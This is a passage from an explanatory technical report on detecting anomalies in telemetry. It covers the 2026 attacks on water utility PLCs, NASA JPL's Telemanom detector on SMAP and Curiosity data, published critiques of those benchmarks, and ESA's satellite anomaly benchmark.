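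### Physical effects and how staff noticed them

Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure to the FBI. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that residents received boil-water notices and that some utilities had to keep running equipment by hand.

In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night, and officials issued a brief boil-water advisory. McLaughlin, who describes both cases, doesn't report whether a person or an automatic alarm detected the failure in Clayton County.

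Utilities in New Jersey lost remote monitoring, but staff went out to operate the equipment by hand and service continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials in New Jersey, Minnesota and Michigan said that the drinking water had remained safe. According to the FBI notice, the damage varied so much because some PLCs controlled equipment while others only monitored it, and because some utilities could switch to manual operation more easily than others.

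Another organisation noticed that the ladder logic, the program a PLC runs, did not match the expected version at several sites. This discovery differed from the one in Braham because staff can find an altered program while the pumps are still working.

### When a controller goes silent

A lockout is the easiest of these effects to detect, because the readings stop. An alarm for missing data only has to measure the time since the last reading, so it doesn't need a model of normal behaviour. In Braham, such an alarm might have saved several hours if the PLC lost contact on Sunday, when the attacks in Minnesota began, but the public accounts don't give the time the pump stopped.

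A learned detector can do worse than a simple check of the time since the last reading. Many of these detectors need a value for every channel at every time step, so the software may fill a gap by repeating the last reading, as a PLC can when it loses its sensors. Whether the detector notices the attack then depends on what the tank was doing when contact was lost. If the tank was at rest, the repeated values look normal until contact returns, but if it was filling, they violate the mass balance at once. The remedy is to give the detector the age of each reading as an extra channel.

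Silence also has many harmless causes. Suppose a utility has ten remote sites, and each loses contact for an hour about once a month because of weather, power cuts or maintenance. An alarm for every silent site would go off about 120 times a year. If the outages were independent, three sites would be silent at once only about once in 120 years. It would happen more often in practice, because a storm or a fault at the phone company can silence several sites together, but three silent sites would still be a much better reason to wake someone than a single silent site.

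The same reasoning applies across utilities. A contractor who sees the same failure at three customers in one night has much stronger evidence of an attack than any one of those customers has. According to the FBI notice, several victims had similar network setups installed by outside contractors. Utilities pooled what they knew only after the attacks were under way, when WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing group, held a call in July to pass on federal intelligence to its 400 or so members.

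### When the display shows false values

False values are harder to detect, because a detector that receives the same false values as the operator may find nothing wrong. How much it can detect depends on where the values are falsified. The FBI advisory mentions false data on operators' displays and on the screens of SCADA systems, which collect readings from many sites in one place, but it doesn't specify whether the underlying records were also false.

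| Where the values change | A detector reading from the PLC receives | A detector reading from the historian receives | A separate sensor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the display | true values | true values | the true level |
| Between the PLC and the historian | true values | false values | the true level |
| Inside the PLC | false values | false values | the true level |

If only the display is false, an ordinary anomaly detector connected to the PLC or the historian could still detect that the tank is draining. Software could also compare the displayed value with the PLC's value and raise an alarm when they differ. This comparison would reveal a false display even while the process is normal, when a model of the process has no anomaly to detect.

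If the values are false inside the PLC, the detector has to rely on inconsistencies between them. A frozen level reading violates the mass balance once the pump runs, but a complete replay of an earlier day's data does not, and even a perfect model of normal operation would not flag it.

A separate sensor solves this problem if its readings travel by a separate route. Suppose the tank from the first section has a second level sensor with its own logger, and both sensors have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of about 7 mm, and an alarm threshold of five standard deviations is 35 mm. If the PLC reports a steady 790 mm while the pump drains the tank by 1 mm a second, the difference reaches the threshold after about 35 seconds. The comparison would also reveal, after about 70 seconds, the drift of just under 0.5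 mm a second that the cumulative sum missed.

Two sensors may also differ by an offset that grows as they age, so staff would have to recalibrate them or widen the threshold. A second sensor connected to the same PLC would add little, because an attacker who controls the PLC could falsify both readings. Instead of a second level sensor, a utility could use a pump's electricity use, which shows whether the pump is running, or a pressure gauge in the street, which shows whether water is reaching customers. An operator can also check the tank in person, which is slow but very hard to falsify.

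### When shutdown and alarm logic no longer works

Disabled safety logic may leave no trace in the telemetry at first. Logic that should stop a pump at dangerously high pressure does nothing while the pressure is normal, so the readings are the same whether or not it works. One victim in the FBI advisory had a program that still ran the downstream equipment, and a detector there might have had nothing to flag until the process approached its limit.

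From that point, a detector outside the PLC could help. Suppose the PLC is meant to shut the tank's inlet valve at 800 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,000 mm. Water enters at 2 litres a second and the pump is off, so the level rises by 1 mm a second. The valve takes up to 15 seconds to close. A rule that the valve must be shut within 20 seconds of the level reaching 800 mm would raise an alarm at 820 mm, three minutes before the overflow. A simple limit check at 950 mm on a separate computer would raise one 50 seconds before the overflow. Both would work without machine learning, as long as the readings are true and the alarm reaches someone without passing through the PLC.

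A detector trained on past recordings could learn the rule about the inlet valve, because the valve closes at the high mark in every normal cycle. It couldn't learn the rule for an emergency shutdown if one had never happened. It might still flag the extreme reading as unusual, but an engineer would have to specify how the equipment should have responded. For rare safety functions, a rule taken from the plant's design is therefore better than one learned from data.

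An attacker who disables the alarm and falsifies the readings would defeat the rule and the limit check, unless those checks use a separate sensor.

### What the agencies advised

The agencies' first recommendation was to disconnect PLCs from the open internet and put any remote access behind protected gateways. This prevents the attack and produces no false alarms, whereas a detector can only report an attack once it has begun. However, CISA warned that even well-run utilities may not know about connections that a contractor or supplier installed.

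The second recommendation was to compare each PLC's program with a copy known to be good. For detecting disabled safety logic, this is more useful than telemetry because it can reveal the change before the process becomes dangerous. It also raises few false alarms, since a program changes only when someone edits it, whereas pressure and flow change all day. Staff need a trustworthy copy, and the FBI advisory tells them to check backups for malicious code before restoring them. Some PLCs also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes, but staff should check the program before using the switch because it locks in whatever program is already there.

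The FBI notice also recommends practising manual operation and routinely testing fail-safe mechanisms. Manual operation limited the harm in New Jersey and Braham. Testing would expose a disabled shutdown before a real emergency. Staff create the condition that should trigger the shutdown and see whether it works, which a passive detector can't do.

The two FBI documents propose monitoring network traffic, logins and changes to equipment settings, but neither recommends anomaly detection on process readings or independent sensors. Their approach is reasonable for attacks that mostly used poorly protected equipment, but it can miss someone with legitimate access who alters the process, as an insider did by hand in the 2017 exercise on SWaT.

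Small utilities also have few people to respond to alarms. McLaughlin quotes one of the two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, who calls himself "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. If a detector raised even one false alarm a day, the two operators would have to investigate it on top of dealing with burst pipes, storms and squirrels in the wiring. In November, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reported on a new group that connects rural utilities with support. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding a project to train AI agents to defend water systems against attackers in real time.

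Future attackers may be harder to detect from telemetry. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that enters infrastructure networks and stays hidden, possibly to cause disruption in a later conflict. As long as the hackers leave the pumps and valves alone, the telemetry stays normal, and only network monitoring or a check of the equipment's programs and settings could find them.

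A utility the size of Braham's should first disconnect exposed PLCs, keep a trusted copy of each program and practise manual operation. It could also cheaply add an alarm for missing readings and one independent sensor on the main tank. A learned detector makes more sense for a larger plant that already has these measures in place and employs someone to investigate the detector's alarms.

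## NASA's detector for the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover

Unlike most small water utilities, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) employs engineers to read telemetry and investigate alarms. In 2017 it gave some of these engineers a learned detector to try on SMAP (Soil Moisture Active Passive), an Earth-orbiting satellite with about 4,000 channels. JPL published the method and its test data in 2018, and the data became one of the most used and most criticised benchmarks in the field.

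### Fixed limits and earlier alternatives

Spacecraft engineers relied on limit checks and looked through plots and summary statistics by hand. Someone who knew the spacecraft had to set the limits for each channel and revise them when conditions changed. Hundman and colleagues at JPL expected this work to become harder as missions produced more data in less time. A proposed lander for Jupiter's moon Europa, for example, would last only 20 to 40 days on the surface and need close monitoring throughout.

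NASA had already tried other methods. Two tools, Orca and IMS, compare new readings with similar past ones. They found every anomaly that engineers identified on one Space Shuttle flight, but they also flagged many harmless events. On the probe Deep Space One, a neural network called ELMER periodically reset the alarm limits. It covered only ten temperature sensors because the probe had little memory and computing power.

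None of these tools used the commands sent to the spacecraft. When a component warms up, the temperature reading alone looks the same whether controllers switched on a heater or the heater switched itself on.

### Forecasting one channel at a time

JPL's detector, Telemanom, uses a separate LSTM network to forecast the next value of each channel. Each network receives the channel's last 250 one-minute averages, or about four hours of history. It also receives columns of zeros and ones that record which of the spacecraft's modules sent or received a command in each minute, but not what the command was.

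Telemanom uses a separate LSTM for each channel. This is more complicated to run than a single network for the whole spacecraft, but Hundman and colleagues found that LSTMs struggle to forecast many channels at once. Separate networks also let an engineer see which channel caused the alarm. However, like the separate forecasters on SWaT, Telemanom can miss readings that are plausible alone but inconsistent with each other.

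Even a good network often forecasts sudden but normal changes poorly, which produces brief spikes in the forecast error. Telemanom therefore smooths the errors with a weighted average that gives recent errors the most weight. SMAP sends its data down in batches, and for each 70-minute batch the detector uses the last 2,100 errors, or 35 hours, to set the threshold above which an error counts as anomalous.

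### Choosing the threshold

Hundman and colleagues tested whether their smoothed errors followed a bell curve and rejected the idea for every channel, so their rule doesn't assume one. It tries several thresholds and keeps the one that best separates a few large errors from the rest. The candidates are

ε = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors, and z runs from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. The rule chooses the ε with the highest value of

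(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²)

Here Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which the mean and standard deviation of the errors fall when all errors above ε are removed. The n removed errors form m unbroken runs. A good threshold removes only a few errors but leaves the rest with a much lower mean and standard deviation.

An invented series has 50 smoothed errors, of which 23 are 1 and 23 are 3. Three consecutive errors are 16, 20 and 16, and a single error elsewhere is 14. The mean is 3.16 and the standard deviation is 4.10.

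| z | Threshold ε | Errors above it | Runs | Fall in mean | Fall in standard deviation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13.4 | 14, 16, 20, 16 | 2 | 37% | 76% | 0.14 |
| 3.0 | 15.4 | 16, 20, 16 | 1 | 29% | 51% | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 1 | 11% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 4.0 | 19.5 | 20 | 1 | 11% | 18% | 0.15 |

The rule picks 15.4 and flags the run of three. Removing the values above the lowest threshold would reduce the series' mean and standard deviation more, but those values include the isolated 14, and the squared penalty for a second run outweighs the gain. If the 14 came from a real fault, Telemanom would miss it.

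Each flagged run then gets a score for its severity:

s = (highest error in the run − ε) / (μ + σ)

In the example this is (20 − 15.4)/(3.16 + 4.10), or about 0.63.

### Pruning weak detections

The rule nearly always flags something, because even a healthy channel has a largest error. Hundman and colleagues therefore added a second step, called pruning. It lists the peak error of each flagged run from highest to lowest, followed by the largest unflagged error, and measures the percentage drop from each number to the next. A run stays flagged only if a drop of more than a set percentage, p, comes anywhere after its peak in the list.

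In the example, the list is 20 and 14, a drop of 30%. This is well above the 13% threshold that JPL used in its main experiment, so the run stays flagged. Hundman and colleagues give a case with two flagged peaks, 0.01396 and 0.01072, and a highest unflagged error of 0.00994. The drops are 23% and 7%. With p set at 10%, the first run remained an anomaly and the second became normal, because its peak was too close to the highest unflagged error.

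Kotowski and colleagues later found another rule in the code that the 2018 paper doesn't properly document. Telemanom never flags a stretch whose smoothed errors stay below 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range of JPL's scaled data. A detector rebuilt from the published formulas alone will therefore differ from Telemanom.

### The 2018 experiment

The test anomalies came from the reports that JPL staff file when something unexpected puts a spacecraft at risk. In *Telemanom*, Constantinou, Hundman and colleagues (2020) quote a typical entry, which lists five channels that had "odd constant values" for about an hour and a half. The team searched such reports for SMAP and for the Mars rover Curiosity (the Mars Science Laboratory mission, or MSL). They checked that each anomaly was visible in the telemetry and marked its start and end by hand. If several channels showed much the same anomaly, they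 kept only one.

| | SMAP | Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Channels | 55 | 27 | 82 |
| Anomalies | 69 | 36 | 105 |
| of which limits would probably miss | 26 | 17 | 43 |
| One-minute values tested | 429,735 | 66,709 | 496,444 |

The test included only anomalies that someone at JPL had noticed and reported, so it doesn't measure how many unreported faults Telemanom would find or miss.

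For each channel, the team tested the detector on about five days of data, from three days before the main anomaly to two days after it. They trained the network on the two days before this test period, or a longer period if those days had too little data. They scored alarms as events, counting any overlap with an anomaly as a detection. The alarm counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

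| Spacecraft | Pruning | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | no | 64 of 69 | 85 | 43.0% | 92.8% |
| SMAP | yes | 59 of 69 | 10 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Curiosity | no | 25 of 36 | 8 | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Curiosity | yes | 25 of 36 | 2 | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Both | no | 89 of 105 | 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| Both | yes | 84 of 105 | 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |

Pruning removed 81 of the 93 false alarms but also lost five real detections, all on SMAP. That is a good tradeoff for engineers who have to look into every alarm. However, the team tuned the settings to balance precision and recall, apparently on these same anomalies, so the results would probably have been somewhat worse on new ones.

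The paper also reports an overall F0.5 of 0.71, but the usual formula gives 0.86 for its precision of 87.5% and recall of 80.0%. Later methods compared against the published 0.71 may therefore have beaten a score that was too low.

The detector found 90% of the anomalies that a well-set limit could probably have caught, and 69% of those that depend on context. The second figure is the paper's best evidence for forecasting, because limits would have missed nearly all of those anomalies. Hundman and colleagues compared their threshold rule with one based on a bell curve, which had a recall of only 66.7% at the same precision. But they didn't compare the LSTM with any simpler forecasting method, so the results don't show that an LSTM was necessary.

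Anomalies were harder to detect on Curiosity than on SMAP. The satellite does much the same thing every day, while the rover drives, drills and takes photographs on a changing schedule, and some of its activities didn't occur in the few days of training data.

### False alarms in the pilot

According to Constantinou and colleagues, Telemanom monitored about 750 of SMAP's channels between August 2017 and May 2018, as the data came down. The team retrained the networks every three days. The detector found several anomalies that engineers confirmed.

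Hundman and colleagues say that the precision they measured in their experiment was too optimistic for the real system. They included only channels with a known anomaly, which implied a rate of about one anomaly per channel every five days. Most channels in a working satellite go much longer without one, but each can still produce false alarms. The SMAP test produced ten false alarms in about 430,000 values. The pilot processed more than a million values a day, so at the same rate the engineers would have received about 23 false alarms a day, or about 200 without pruning.

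According to Hundman and colleagues, even a couple of false alarms can put engineers off a new tool, and the false-alarm rate was a major obstacle to making Telemanom a central part of their work. The team therefore set a minimum severity score for channels that raised too many alarms. This reduces the number of alarms, but a real fault on one of those channels has to be more severe to trigger one. Engineers could also mark alarms as true or false, and the system learned to suppress the kinds they had rejected.

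One of the pilot's confirmed detections was a partial solar eclipse on 15 February 2018. An eclipse disturbs a solar-powered satellite, but controllers can predict it, and Kotowski and colleagues would class it as a rare nominal event. SMAP's radar had failed earlier, and the team also ran Telemanom on data from the two months before that failure. It flagged many of the oddities that reviewers had found afterward. Engineers with those alarms might have investigated sooner, but Constantinou and colleagues don't claim that this could have saved the radar.

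### What JPL released, and how others used it

JPL put the code and data online in a repository also called *Telemanom*. Each channel has its own file, with one column of telemetry and 24 or 54 columns of command information. The team removed dates and channel names, but the first letter of each channel's label still gives its type, such as P for power.

*An Anomaly Detection Method for Satellites Using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2022) found almost no correlation between the anonymised command columns and the telemetry, and dropped those columns. The command information was supposed to set Telemanom apart from earlier tools.

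The scaling is also unrealistic. JPL scaled each channel to run from −1 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in the test data, which a live detector wouldn't have yet. If the anomaly is a huge spike, it also sets the scale and squeezes all the normal readings into a narrow band.

Kotowski and colleagues point out that many researchers make the more common mistake of treating SMAP as 55 channels recorded at the same time, as in the SWaT data. The 55 files cover separate stretches of time with no common clock, so a network can't learn from them how the channels depend on each other. *Mamba Adaptive Anomaly Transformer with association discrepancy for time series* (2025) makes a more basic error, saying that SMAP contains soil samples and telemetry from the Mars rover, although the satellite measures soil on Earth. *CLOSURE* (October 2026) is more careful. It still describes the two datasets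 among its benchmarks but warns that the command columns are not sensors.

### Wu and Keogh's four charges

The best-known criticism of these datasets is by Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. They examined popular benchmarks from NASA, Yahoo, the AI company Numenta and others, and concluded that researchers should abandon them.

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code can solve it. In about half of the NASA cases, they write, the anomaly differs from normal values by many orders of magnitude. In others, a changing signal suddenly becomes constant, which a program can detect by looking for three equal values in a row. They consider perhaps 10% of the cases mildly challenging. These shares are estimates, but for Yahoo's data they searched systematically and solved 316 of 367 series with one line of code each.

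This criticism and JPL's finding that limits would miss 41% of the anomalies can both be true, because a one-line test for repeated values finds the frozen readings that limit checks miss. The criticism therefore doesn't justify relying on the old limit alarms, but it does weaken the case for a neural network, since a few simple tests might have done nearly as well.

The usual reply is that someone who has seen the anomaly can always write a line of code to catch it. In the Numenta forum thread *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, named after the paper, one user argued that a fair test would apply the same line to all 58 of Numenta's series. This good objection also applies to NASA's data, where a test for frozen values would raise constant false alarms on a status channel that normally stays the same for days. Another user in the thread first dismissed the paper,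 then withdrew much of the criticism after corresponding with its author.

A single anomaly takes up more than half of the test data in channels D-2, M-1 and M-2, and at least a third in about a dozen others. This is unrealistic, because real spacecraft are almost never in trouble for half the time. If half of the readings are anomalous, a detector that flags everything has a point-wise F1 of 0.67. Point adjustment also inflates scores most when anomalies are long. JPL's own results were less affected because it scored detections by event rather than by reading.

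The density of anomalies is high partly because Hundman and colleagues cut the data to five days around each anomaly to limit the computing. Wu and Keogh responded with a new archive in which every test series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. *PaAno* (2026) calls that restriction unrealistic too. It removes the need to decide whether to raise an alarm at all, which was the hardest part of the SMAP pilot. Wu and Keogh accept that false alarms need a separate test.

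Curiosity's channel G-1 is wrongly labelled. Its one labelled anomaly is a period when the signal freezes, but Wu and Keogh show two unlabelled periods in the same test data when it freezes in almost the same way. A detector that found all three would be scored as raising two false alarms.

They concede that JPL may have had information that justified the difference. A signal can freeze because an instrument has failed or because controllers switched it off, and the released command columns don't contain enough information to tell which. It is also possible that nobody reported the other two. An incident report is good evidence of a problem, but problems can go unreported, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that everything was fine.

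**Failures at the end.** If a recording stops when the machine breaks, the anomaly is always near the end, and a detector that flags the last reading will often be right. Wu and Keogh say this affects the NASA data, but their graph shows only Yahoo's data. JPL's test periods were meant to continue for two days after the main anomaly began, so this is probably the weakest of the four criticisms for SMAP and Curiosity. Flagging a reading about three-fifths of the way through a test period might work better than flagging the last one.

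*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) replies that the order may be natural, since a system is more likely to work first and fail later. That is true of machines, but an engineer can't use a fault's position in a file, because the telemetry they monitor has no known end.

Wu and Keogh also ran Telemanom on a minute of heartbeat data with one abnormal beat. Both Telemanom and a much older method, which looks for the stretch of data least like any other, gave the abnormal beat their highest score. After Wu and Keogh added noise, the older method still scored that beat highest, but Telemanom gave its highest score to another part of the recording. A test on one heartbeat recording is weak evidence about spacecraft, but the result fits their complaint that nobody had shown deep networks to be better than simpler methods.

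Kotowski and colleagues designed a new benchmark to address all four criticisms. A modified Telemanom did best on it for one of two European missions. The 2018 scores remain a useful record of how one detector performed on 105 known anomalies, but they are a poor guide to how well current detectors work. A slightly higher score on the same data is little evidence of progress.

### Use in operations since 2018

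After the SMAP pilot, JPL began to extend Telemanom to Curiosity. Constantinou and colleagues report that an early version, using a few temperature channels, detected the Martian dust storm that ended the older rover Opportunity's mission. They planned to offer the detector as a service to other missions, but it is unclear whether it became a routine tool.

JPL did put a simpler detector into daily use. *MSL Telecom Automated Anomaly Detection* (Mukai, Towfic and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team responsible for Curiosity's radio equipment automated its checks. The system keeps the fixed limits and adds two methods. For slow changes, it tracks the daily minimum, maximum and average of temperatures, currents, voltages and radio power, and operators compare these with values from the same season in earlier Martian years. For changes over minutes or hours, it uses principal component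 analysis to compare the shape of each signal with normal ones, and flags unusual signals for a person to review.

The team reports that this cut its workload by 90% and made detection more reliable. Its task was easier than Telemanom's because it covered one subsystem it knew well, while Telemanom had to handle hundreds of varied channels. The narrower scope may matter more for acceptance than the choice of algorithm.

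In other JPL work, Sabzehi and Rollins developed autoencoders to find anomalies in Curiosity's driving (*Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, 2024), though it isn't clear whether operators adopted them.

*Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (2023) describes NOSTRADAMUS, a detector that the French space agency CNES uses on the ground. It summarises each day of telemetry as a set of numbers and uses a one-class SVM to measure how far that day lies from the boundary around normal days. Engineers see one score per day, which can't warn them of a sudden failure but limits how often the detector can interrupt them.

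Detection on board is harder. A probe far from Earth can't send down all its telemetry, and by the time engineers read what arrives, it may be too late to act. With support from the European Space Agency, the company Huld has developed a detector for the agency's asteroid probe Hera. Málek (2025), in *Hera AI FDIR*, presents it as a way to catch unfamiliar behaviour that stays within the fixed limits. In the accompanying slides, Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues (2025) still listed fitting the software to LEON3, a processor design used on spacecraft, as a challenge. It is unclear whether the detector has run in flight. ELMER ran on a spacecraft two decades earlier, but only for ten temperature sensors.

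## The European Space Agency's benchmark of satellite telemetry

NASA's public recordings cover only a few days around each known fault. In 2024 the European Space Agency (ESA) released years of continuous telemetry from three satellites, in which engineers had marked every unusual event they could find. Kotowski and colleagues built a benchmark on two of the missions and tested eight common detection methods on it. None was good enough to use in a control room. A few did well on a small set of channels, but nearly all of their alarms were false on a full set.

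### The dataset

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| of which monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Kinds of command | 698 | 123 |
| Data points | 775 million | 777 million |
| Length of the record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |
| Share of data points in marked events | 1.8% | 0.6% |

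Together the two missions have 176 channels, about 1.55 billion data points and 844 marked events. The 2024 paper gives totals of 148 anomalies and 690 rare nominal events, but its figures for each mission add up to 149 and 691. The journal version, *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2026), gives the higher totals. It also counts the third mission, which brings the dataset to 224 channels, 2.3 billion data points and 1,430 events.

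About 40% of the channels in the two missions only provide context. They include status flags, counters and the satellite's position. Engineers either expect no anomalies in these channels or couldn't recognise one without outside information. A detector may use these channels as input but should not raise alarms about them.

Mission 2 has about 20 rare nominal events for every anomaly, so a detector that flags everything unusual would mostly flag events that operators had planned.

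### How engineers marked the events

Airbus, the Polish company KP Labs and ESA's operations centre produced the dataset in an 18-month project, according to the European Space Agency's *ESA Anomaly Dataset* (2025). The team surveyed spacecraft engineers to find missions with past anomalies that were hard to catch with fixed limits. It then started from ESA's anomaly reports, which engineers write for each other and not for training software. The reports usually give approximate times and a few of the affected channels, and they often leave out well-known anomalies and rare nominal events.

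The machine-learning specialists therefore went through the whole record. They also ran detectors over it in several rounds to find events that people had overlooked. One was a day-long change in Mission 1 that the engineers had missed. It turned out to be a rare nominal event. The labels are probably more complete than NASA's, which depended on someone filing a report, but the new labels may favour the kinds of event that existing detectors can find.

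Each channel has its own labels, because one fault can affect different channels at different times. If the same cause disturbs the satellite several times in a row, the disturbances count as one event. The labelled start times are more reliable than the end times, because a long anomaly often fades out gradually.

Whether an event is an anomaly depends on its cause, which the telemetry alone may not reveal. In four of Mission 1's event classes, similar changes in the same channel are sometimes anomalies and sometimes rare nominal events, depending on the commands. ESA's engineers accept an alarm the first time a new kind of rare nominal event occurs, but not after that. To meet this standard, a detector would have to learn from a single alarm that an operator rejects, which none of the tested methods could do.

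The team left Mission 3 out of the benchmark because it has only eight anomalies, all easy to detect. It also has 397 communication gaps, 156 stretches of invalid data, long periods in which signals don't change, and no commands. It remains in the dataset for anyone who wants to study such problems.

### What anonymisation rules out

ESA replaced the names of missions, channels and commands with numbers. It rescaled the values so that each group of similar channels runs from 0 to 1. It stretched each mission's timeline by a secret factor and moved its start to 1 January 2000. Kotowski and colleagues checked that deterministic methods gave the same results on the altered data as on the original.

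Designers therefore can't use physics the way engineers used the mass balance of a water tank. They can't match a heater command to the heater's temperature by name, or expect more faults when the Sun is active. ESA's own engineers have this information, so a detector built in-house might do better than detectors do on the benchmark. Because the timeline is stretched, false alarms also come more often in real time than they appear to in the data.

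### An ordered set of measures

Engineers at ESA's operations centre ranked what they wanted from a detector, and the benchmark scores each wish separately.

| Priority | What operators want | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few false alarms and few missed events | Event-wise F0.5 |
| 2 | The affected subsystems, then the affected channels | F0.5 for the subsystems or channels named in each event |
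| 3 | One alarm per event | Detected events / (detected events + repeated alarms) |
| 4 | The right start time | Timing curve |
| 5 | The right extent | Closeness of flagged stretches to real events |

The benchmark ranks detectors on the highest-priority criterion first and uses the next criterion only to break ties. A detector that identifies exactly when anomalies occur will still rank lower if it raises too many false alarms.

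The first measure uses Sehili and Zhang's corrected event-wise precision, which shrinks in proportion to the normal time that a detector flags.

The second priority matters because an alarm that doesn't name a channel would leave engineers to search thousands of them. Engineers first check which subsystem, such as power or thermal control, is affected, and then check its channels. They also prefer an incomplete list of affected channels to one that includes many normal channels.

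For the fourth priority, the team surveyed engineers on how much an early or late alarm is worth. An alarm at the exact start of an anomaly scores 1. If the anomaly lasts an hour and no other anomaly came shortly before it, an alarm 15 minutes late scores 0.95 and one 15 minutes early scores 0.46. Early alarms score lower because an operator who checks the telemetry and finds nothing wrong is likely to treat the alarm as false.

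### Mission 1: almost perfect precision on six channels

Kotowski and colleagues trained each method on the first half of a mission and tested it on the second. They did this once with all channels and once with a small subset that engineers commonly watch (six channels on Mission 1). They tested two versions of the adapted Telemanom, JPL's forecasting detector. The pruned version ignores any stretch in which the smoothed forecast error stays below 0.007. The team picked this threshold after looking at errors in the training data and calls the choice highly subjective.

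| Detector | Six channels: precision | Recall | F0.5 | All channels: precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Telemanom, not pruned | 0.148 | 0.894 | 0.178 | 0.007 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Limit at five standard deviations | 0.288 | 0.169 | 0.253 | 0.002 | 0.761 | 0.003 |
| DC-VAE, a recent autoencoder | 0.063 | 0.338 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
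| Isolation forest | <0.001 | 0.585 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.967 | <0.001 |

The pruned Telemanom detected about 28 events, so a single false alarm would have lowered its precision to 0.97. Since its precision was 0.999, it must have raised no false alarms in seven years of data. The missing 0.001 is the correction for normal time that it flagged around real events.

The pruned version's recall is low in the main results mostly because it missed harmless events. No method in the benchmark can tell anomalies from rare nominal events, so the main results count both as events to detect. In separate results for anomalies alone, the pruned version had a recall of 0.862, or 25 of 29. That leaves about three detections among some 37 rare nominal events. The unpruned version detected 27 anomalies and about 32 rare nominal events. Pruning therefore lost two anomalies, but it removed every false alarm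 and about 29 alarms for rare nominal events, which operators didn't want but the main score counts as detections.

Telemanom scored only 0.20 on timing. About 24 of its 28 alarms began before the event did, partly because it smooths its forecast errors over time. DC-VAE scored as high as 0.90 on timing, but it had already fallen behind Telemanom because of its false alarms. The six channels also don't cover the whole satellite. Of the 55 anomalies in the second half of the mission, 26 didn't affect any of the six, and a control room that relied on this detector would have learned of 25.

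The simpler methods did badly on Mission 1 mainly because of noise and changing sampling rates. All the tested methods need evenly spaced readings, so the team filled each gap by repeating the last value. When a channel's sampling rate changed, the repeated values left small irregularities that several methods flagged as anomalies.

### Why more channels bring more false alarms

On all channels of Mission 1, the pruned Telemanom had a precision of 0.050, or about 19 false alarms for each correct one. It detected about 80 events, so it raised roughly 1,500 false alarms, more than one every two days on the stretched timeline. These false alarms came from 58 monitored channels, and a satellite can have thousands.

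This is partly because every added channel can raise its own false alarms. But 58 channels is only about ten times as many as six, which can't explain a jump from zero to 1,500.

A second test suggests another cause. Kotowski and colleagues scored the Telemanom model trained on all channels on only the original six. Its precision was still just 0.043, compared with 0.999 for the version trained on those six alone. On Mission 2, the same comparison gave 0.268 against 0.978. Both versions were scored on the same number of channels, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

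Kotowski and colleagues had replaced Telemanom's separate networks, one per channel, with a single network that forecasts every channel, because training dozens of networks could have taken months on one computer. In a shared network, a disturbance in one channel can spoil the forecasts for others, and they found that false detections often spread to unrelated channels. When the pruned version detected an event on the full set, only about a quarter of the channels it flagged were affected.

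Separate networks might therefore have prevented many of these false alarms, but they would have required a lot of computation. Each network could still take several channels as input, which it would need to detect faults that show only in the relation between channels. For example, in one Mission 2 anomaly, channel 81 drifts away from channel 73, which can be detected only by looking at both.

### Mission 2: a high score that missed the anomalies

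Simple methods performed best on Mission 2. On a subset of 11 channels, the top method was an isolation forest, trained without fault labels, that scored 17 consecutive readings together. The figures for all channels are from the journal version.

| Detector | 11 channels: precision | Recall | F0.5 | All channels: precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on windows | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.034 | 0.746 | 0.042 |
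| Telemanom, pruned | 0.978 | 0.540 | 0.842 | 0.058 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| Principal component classifier | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.997 | 0.079 |
| Limit at five standard deviations | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.075 | 0.052 | 0.992 | 0.064 |

Most events in the 11 channels are rare nominal events that cause sudden, large changes in the signal, and these are the easiest kind for an isolation forest to separate. Forecasting was harder for Telemanom because Mission 2 has no clear repeating cycle and many of its events follow commands, which the small subsets leave out.

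The best method on all channels is less certain. In the 2024 version, the limit at five standard deviations came first, with an F0.5 of 0.241. The journal version lists that method at 0.064 and ranks the principal component classifier first. But all three of the journal version's figures for the limit are identical to those for the unpruned Telemanom, so they may be a copying error. Whichever version is right, at least three in four alarms were false.

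The isolation forest had the highest F0.5 in the benchmark's main results, 0.949, but it detected none of the anomalies. The main results count all events, and of the 349 test events in those channels, 345 were rare nominal events and four were anomalies. A detector could therefore miss all four anomalies with little effect on its score. An operator using the isolation forest would have received more than 300 alarms about planned or expected changes and none about a fault.

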